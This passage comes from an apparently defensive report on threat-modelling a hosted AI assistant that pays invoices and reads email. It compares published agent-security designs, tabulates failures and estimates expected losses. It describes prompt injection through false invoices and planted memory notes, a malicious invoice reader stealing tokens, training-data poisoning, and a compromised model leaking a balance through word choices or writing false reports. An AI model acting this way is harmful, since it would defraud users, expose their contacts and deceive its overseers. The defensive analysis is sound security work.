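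Zou and colleagues classify a poor decision that complies with the rules as a reliability issue, not a security violation, even when an attacker caused it by exploiting the model's reasoning errors. If the rules let the assistant pay new tradespeople up to 200 euros, a fraudster could persuade it to pay a plausible false invoice for 180 euros. The user's loss wouldn't count as a security violation under this definition, because the payment broke no rule.

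Human approval creates a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues list approvals among their trusted inputs, and Zhang places the person who approves an action in the trusted computing base. If the user confirms a false account number, both designs treat the payment as authorised. Zhang's runtime limits the damage because an approval can't replace a missing permission. A user who hurriedly approves a payment of 1,800 euros still can't send it if the runtime permits only 200. Zhao and colleagues add that people must keep final responsibility for transferring funds, which is sensible but doesn't help a user who has been deceived.

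Pirch and colleagues assume that pairing is secure, so their threat model omits a relative who picks up the paired phone. It also excludes the control page, where OpenClaw had its one-click flaw. Zou and colleagues assume that an agent cannot bypass their security layer, and they make whoever installs the system responsible for ensuring this. An owner who forgets about a card saved in the browser would therefore unknowingly undermine the security guarantee.

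Covert channels matter less to most users, but they show why no design can rule out every leak. Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent can transmit information through its choice of words. A compromised model can leak one bit each time it chooses between two equally polite phrases, so 14 choices could reveal a balance of up to 16,383 euros to the nearest euro. Fixed templates and message limits slow this kind of leak.

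A dishonest employee of the provider is largely outside all four models. In a hosted assistant, the administrator who can edit the database works for the provider. Zhang's model treats this administrator as trusted, although he could alter the records that would expose him.

### A threat model for the invoice assistant

Suppose the user subscribes to a hosted assistant that can read her bank balance, read and send her email, keep notes and use a downloaded invoice reader. The assistant can also propose payments from an account holding 6,000 euros. The runtime checks each account number against a payee list that the model can't edit, and she confirms every payment on her phone. Her savings are at another bank, which she hasn't connected to the assistant.

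The 6,000 euros are the most obvious asset. The savings also belong on the list if the second bank sends password-reset links to the connected mailbox. Other assets are the contents of the mailbox, the stored credentials, the user's ability to get into her own accounts, and her reputation with people who receive messages in her name. She also needs to protect the records of what she asked for and what the system did, because a bank may ask for them.

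The user is the only principal, but the threat model must also include her contacts, because her mailbox holds their messages, addresses and perhaps medical news. They can't change the assistant's settings and may never learn that it exists. Anyone who shares her bank account could also lose money.

The adversaries differ mainly in the access and knowledge they start with. An opportunistic fraudster has an email address and sends the same text to thousands of people. A fraudster targeting a particular user may control the plumber's mailbox and know that the plumber repaired the boiler. The publisher of the invoice reader already has code or instructions inside the system.

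A household member may know the phone's PIN, the user's habits and the answers to her security questions. He may want to read her messages rather than take her money, and if he has access to her phone, he can also delete the alerts. An insider at the provider may have access to stored credentials and logs for many customers. The threat model must also cover failures without an adversary, such as the assistant misreading an invoice or working around a limit.

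These people can enter through emails and attachments, transaction descriptions, web pages, saved notes, component updates, the paired phone, the runtime's control page and the provider's own administrative tools. The weights of the central model are another entry point, for anyone able to poison the training data. The user's defences rest on five assumptions:

1. Every payment goes through the runtime's check, and the assistant has no other way to pay.
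2. Nobody can change the payee list without a confirmation on a screen that the model doesn't write.
3. Only the user can unlock her phone and approve a payment.
4. The bank sends alerts directly to her, not through the assistant.
5. The provider keeps its employees out of her data.

She can check the first four herself, at least in part. She has to take the fifth on trust.

#### What happens when each part fails

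The table takes one failure at a time. Each row assumes that the other parts still work.

| What fails | Main control | What remains if the control fails | How the user finds out | Revocation and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming text: an invoice gives a false account number | The payee list | Her confirmation and the bank's check of the payee's name | The plumber sends a reminder | She asks the bank to recall the transfer and removes the false payee |
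| Memory: a note gives the plumber a new account | A record of each note's source | The payee list and her confirmation | The number differs from earlier payments | She deletes the note and its copies, then checks later payments |
| Invoice reader: it steals a mailbox token | Isolation from stored credentials | Any limits on what the token permits | The mail service reports a strange login | She cancels the token and removes the reader and any task it scheduled; the mail stays exposed |
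| Central model: an attacker controls its output | The payee list, and limits on outgoing messages | Her confirmation for payments; nothing for data already sent | The bank's alert contradicts the assistant's report | She disconnects every account and changes to another model |
| Runtime: an attacker can switch off its checks | Prompt security updates | A spending cap set at the bank | The bank reports a payment she never confirmed | She disconnects the assistant at the bank and the mail service, and replaces all credentials |
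| Phone: a household member approves a payment | A PIN and fingerprint that only she can use | The payee list and the cap | The bank statement or the approval history | She unpairs the phone, changes the PIN, removes other fingerprints and disputes the payment |
| Provider: an insider reads or uses her accounts | The provider's access rules | The bank's cap; nothing for data | The provider notifies her, or she never learns of it | She disconnects the accounts and requests deletion, but can't recover copies |
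| No attacker: the assistant pays the wrong amount | Her confirmation | The cap | The bank's record differs from the invoice | She asks the plumber for a refund |

The row for the central model needs the most care. A compromised model can keep writing false reports and misleading notes, so the user should not ask it what went wrong. She should start the replacement model with an empty memory and re-enter the plumber's account number from an old paper invoice.

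Several controls may depend on the same part. The payee list and the confirmation both run in the runtime, so an attacker who takes it over can turn both off. Suppose each of three controls fails to stop one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If there is also a 1% chance that the attacker controls the runtime and disables them together, the total is

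0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%,

or about 11 times as high. A fourth control in the same runtime would hardly change this, whereas a cap at the bank would still apply.

### Detection, revocation and recovery

The user needs at least one source of information that the assistant can't influence. The simplest is a bank alert for every payment. It must go directly to her phone, because an assistant that manages her inbox could archive an email before she sees it. The assistant's own log is weaker evidence, since Pirch and colleagues were able to tamper with the log files of three of the four assistants they studied.

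Zou and colleagues propose comparing what the agent said it would do with a record of what it did. This would reveal a payment the agent claims to have made but didn't, or a message it sent but never mentioned. It would not reveal that a correctly recorded payment meant for a plumber went to a fraudster. Only the plumber or the receiving bank can report that, and the plumber may take weeks to complain. The user can shorten the delay by asking him to confirm that he received the first payment to any new account.

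Data theft is harder to notice because nothing disappears from the mailbox. The user can add an invented contact with an email address that she uses nowhere else. A message to that address suggests that someone has copied her contacts, but a lack of messages does not rule out theft.

When something goes wrong, the user should call the bank first, because the chance of stopping a transfer falls quickly. In the euro area, an instant transfer arrives within ten seconds. She should then secure the mailbox by changing its password, ending all open sessions and cancelling the assistant's token on the mail service's own website. Changing the password alone may leave the token valid. She should do all this before resetting her other passwords, because the attacker may otherwise receive the reset links.

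The user should save the logs and approval history before deleting the assistant, because she may need them for the bank. Sub-agents and scheduled tasks can have their own access. Zou and colleagues' design links each sub-agent's identity to that of the agent that created it, so cancelling the first identity cancels all the others. In other systems, the user has to look for each connection separately.

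If the connection fails after a payment order has gone out, Zhang's runtime marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly resend the order. A user whose assistant lacks this feature should check her bank account before retrying.

Participants in NIST's workshop warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can respond, MeriTalk reports. A built-in delay helps more than the user's vigilance. If the runtime holds the first payment to any new payee for 24 hours, the user has time to phone the plumber to check the request, and most plumbers can wait a day to be paid. Whether the bank must refund a completed payment depends on the liability rules described earlier.

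### Expected loss and worst-case loss

The path table doesn't show which failure deserves the most attention. One way to compare them is by expected loss, which for each path is

attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. No published study measures how often fraudsters attack personal assistants. We assume that the bank caps payments at 200 euros each and 400 euros per month, and that the user notices the theft within a month.

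| Path (illustrative numbers) | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss | With the caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False invoice for an ordinary amount | 10 | 2% | €180 | €36 | €36 |
| False invoice for a large amount | 1 | 1% | €4,000 | €40 | €2 |
| Attacker takes over the runtime and empties the account | 0.01 | 10% | €6,000 | €6 | €0.40 |
| Mailbox contents leak | 10 | 0.1% | €5,000 | €50 | €50 |
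| Total | | | | €132 | €88.40 |

The calculation for the large invoice assumes that the fraudster learns of the cap and asks for 200 euros instead. The 5,000 euros for the mailbox represent the cost of dealing with identity theft, since nobody can reliably price ten years of private letters.

The caps reduce the expected loss by about a third, from 132 to 88 euros a year, and the largest possible loss from the connected account from 6,000 euros to 400. They don't reduce the loss from the ordinary false invoice, which is below the limit, or from the leaked mailbox. If the thief uses the mailbox to reset the password for her savings, she could lose far more than 6,000 euros, because the caps apply only to the connected account.

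A payee list, by contrast, mainly reduces the expected loss. If it lowers the chance that an ordinary false invoice succeeds from 2% to 0.2%, the expected loss from that attack path falls from 36 euros to 3.60 euros. The worst case stays the same if an attacker who takes over the runtime can edit the list.

A cap can increase the expected loss if it makes the user careless. Suppose she stops confirming payments under 200 euros because the cap seems to protect her, and the chance that an ordinary false invoice succeeds rises to 10%. That path alone would then cost her an expected 180 euros a year, more than all four paths together did without the caps.

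The average also describes a single user's experience poorly. With these numbers, a false invoice for an ordinary amount succeeds about once in five years, and in most years the user loses nothing. Someone who can easily replace 180 euros but needs the 6,000 for rent should give more weight to the worst case. A provider with a million customers can plan around the average only if failures are largely independent, but a faulty update can cause failures for many customers at once.

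The result depends heavily on guesses. If the 2% were really 20%, the first path would cost 360 euros a year, and if it were 0.2%, it would cost 3.60. A modeller should therefore calculate with a low and a high estimate, and trust a ranking of the paths only if it is the same under both. In this example the ranking changes, because the ordinary invoice could be either the most expensive path or one of the cheapest.

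### Tests, revisions and the choice not to connect

Each assumption in a threat model should have a test that could prove it wrong. The user can run several with little risk:

- She sends herself a harmless invoice in a known tradesman's name, with the number of another account she owns. If the assistant proposes the payment without a warning about the new number, the payee check doesn't work as she thought.
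- She asks the assistant to buy something cheap through the browser. If the purchase goes through without the runtime's check, the assistant has another way to pay.
- She makes a payment of one euro and times the bank's alert. If the alert reaches her only through the assistant, she has no independent warning.
- She withdraws access to the mailbox, then asks about an email that arrived afterwards. If the assistant can answer, the withdrawal hasn't taken effect, as a customer of the hosted assistant Instinct complained.

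Developers can test how the runtime handles a compromised model by replacing the model with a script that requests forbidden actions. This is a stricter test than asking a real model to misbehave, because a cautious model may refuse, which would hide weaknesses in the runtime.

Passing a series of tests only limits how wrong an assumption can be, and one failure is enough to refute it. Zhang reports no unauthorised effects in 119 cases, and Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios included no successful attacks, but neither result establishes a failure rate of zero. Zhang's cases came from the system's own evaluation, so an attacker may find situations that it doesn't include.

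The user should revise the threat model whenever she connects an account, installs a component or changes a permission to "always allow". A new central LLM, a change in the product's default settings or a new person in the household can also invalidate its assumptions. A near miss, such as a false invoice that she noticed only at the confirmation screen, also calls for a revision because the earlier controls failed.

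The best control for some accounts is to leave them unconnected. If the user pays 30 invoices a year and the assistant saves her two minutes on each, the payment connection saves her an hour a year. She can keep much of that benefit by letting the assistant prepare the transfer and entering the order herself, or by connecting a separate account that holds 300 euros and has no overdraft. Neither option protects her mailbox, but she could forward individual invoices to an assistant that has no access to the rest of her mail.

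Forwarding single invoices also protects the user's contacts, who have no say in what she connects. But it would be a poor choice for someone who can't manage her correspondence without help, perhaps because of a disability, and for whom unpaid bills are a bigger danger than fraud. Someone who mainly wants to save a few minutes has much less reason to accept an attack path that could cause a loss she would never discover or could not reverse. The clearest example of such a path in the invoice assistant is a provider's employee reading the mailbox.
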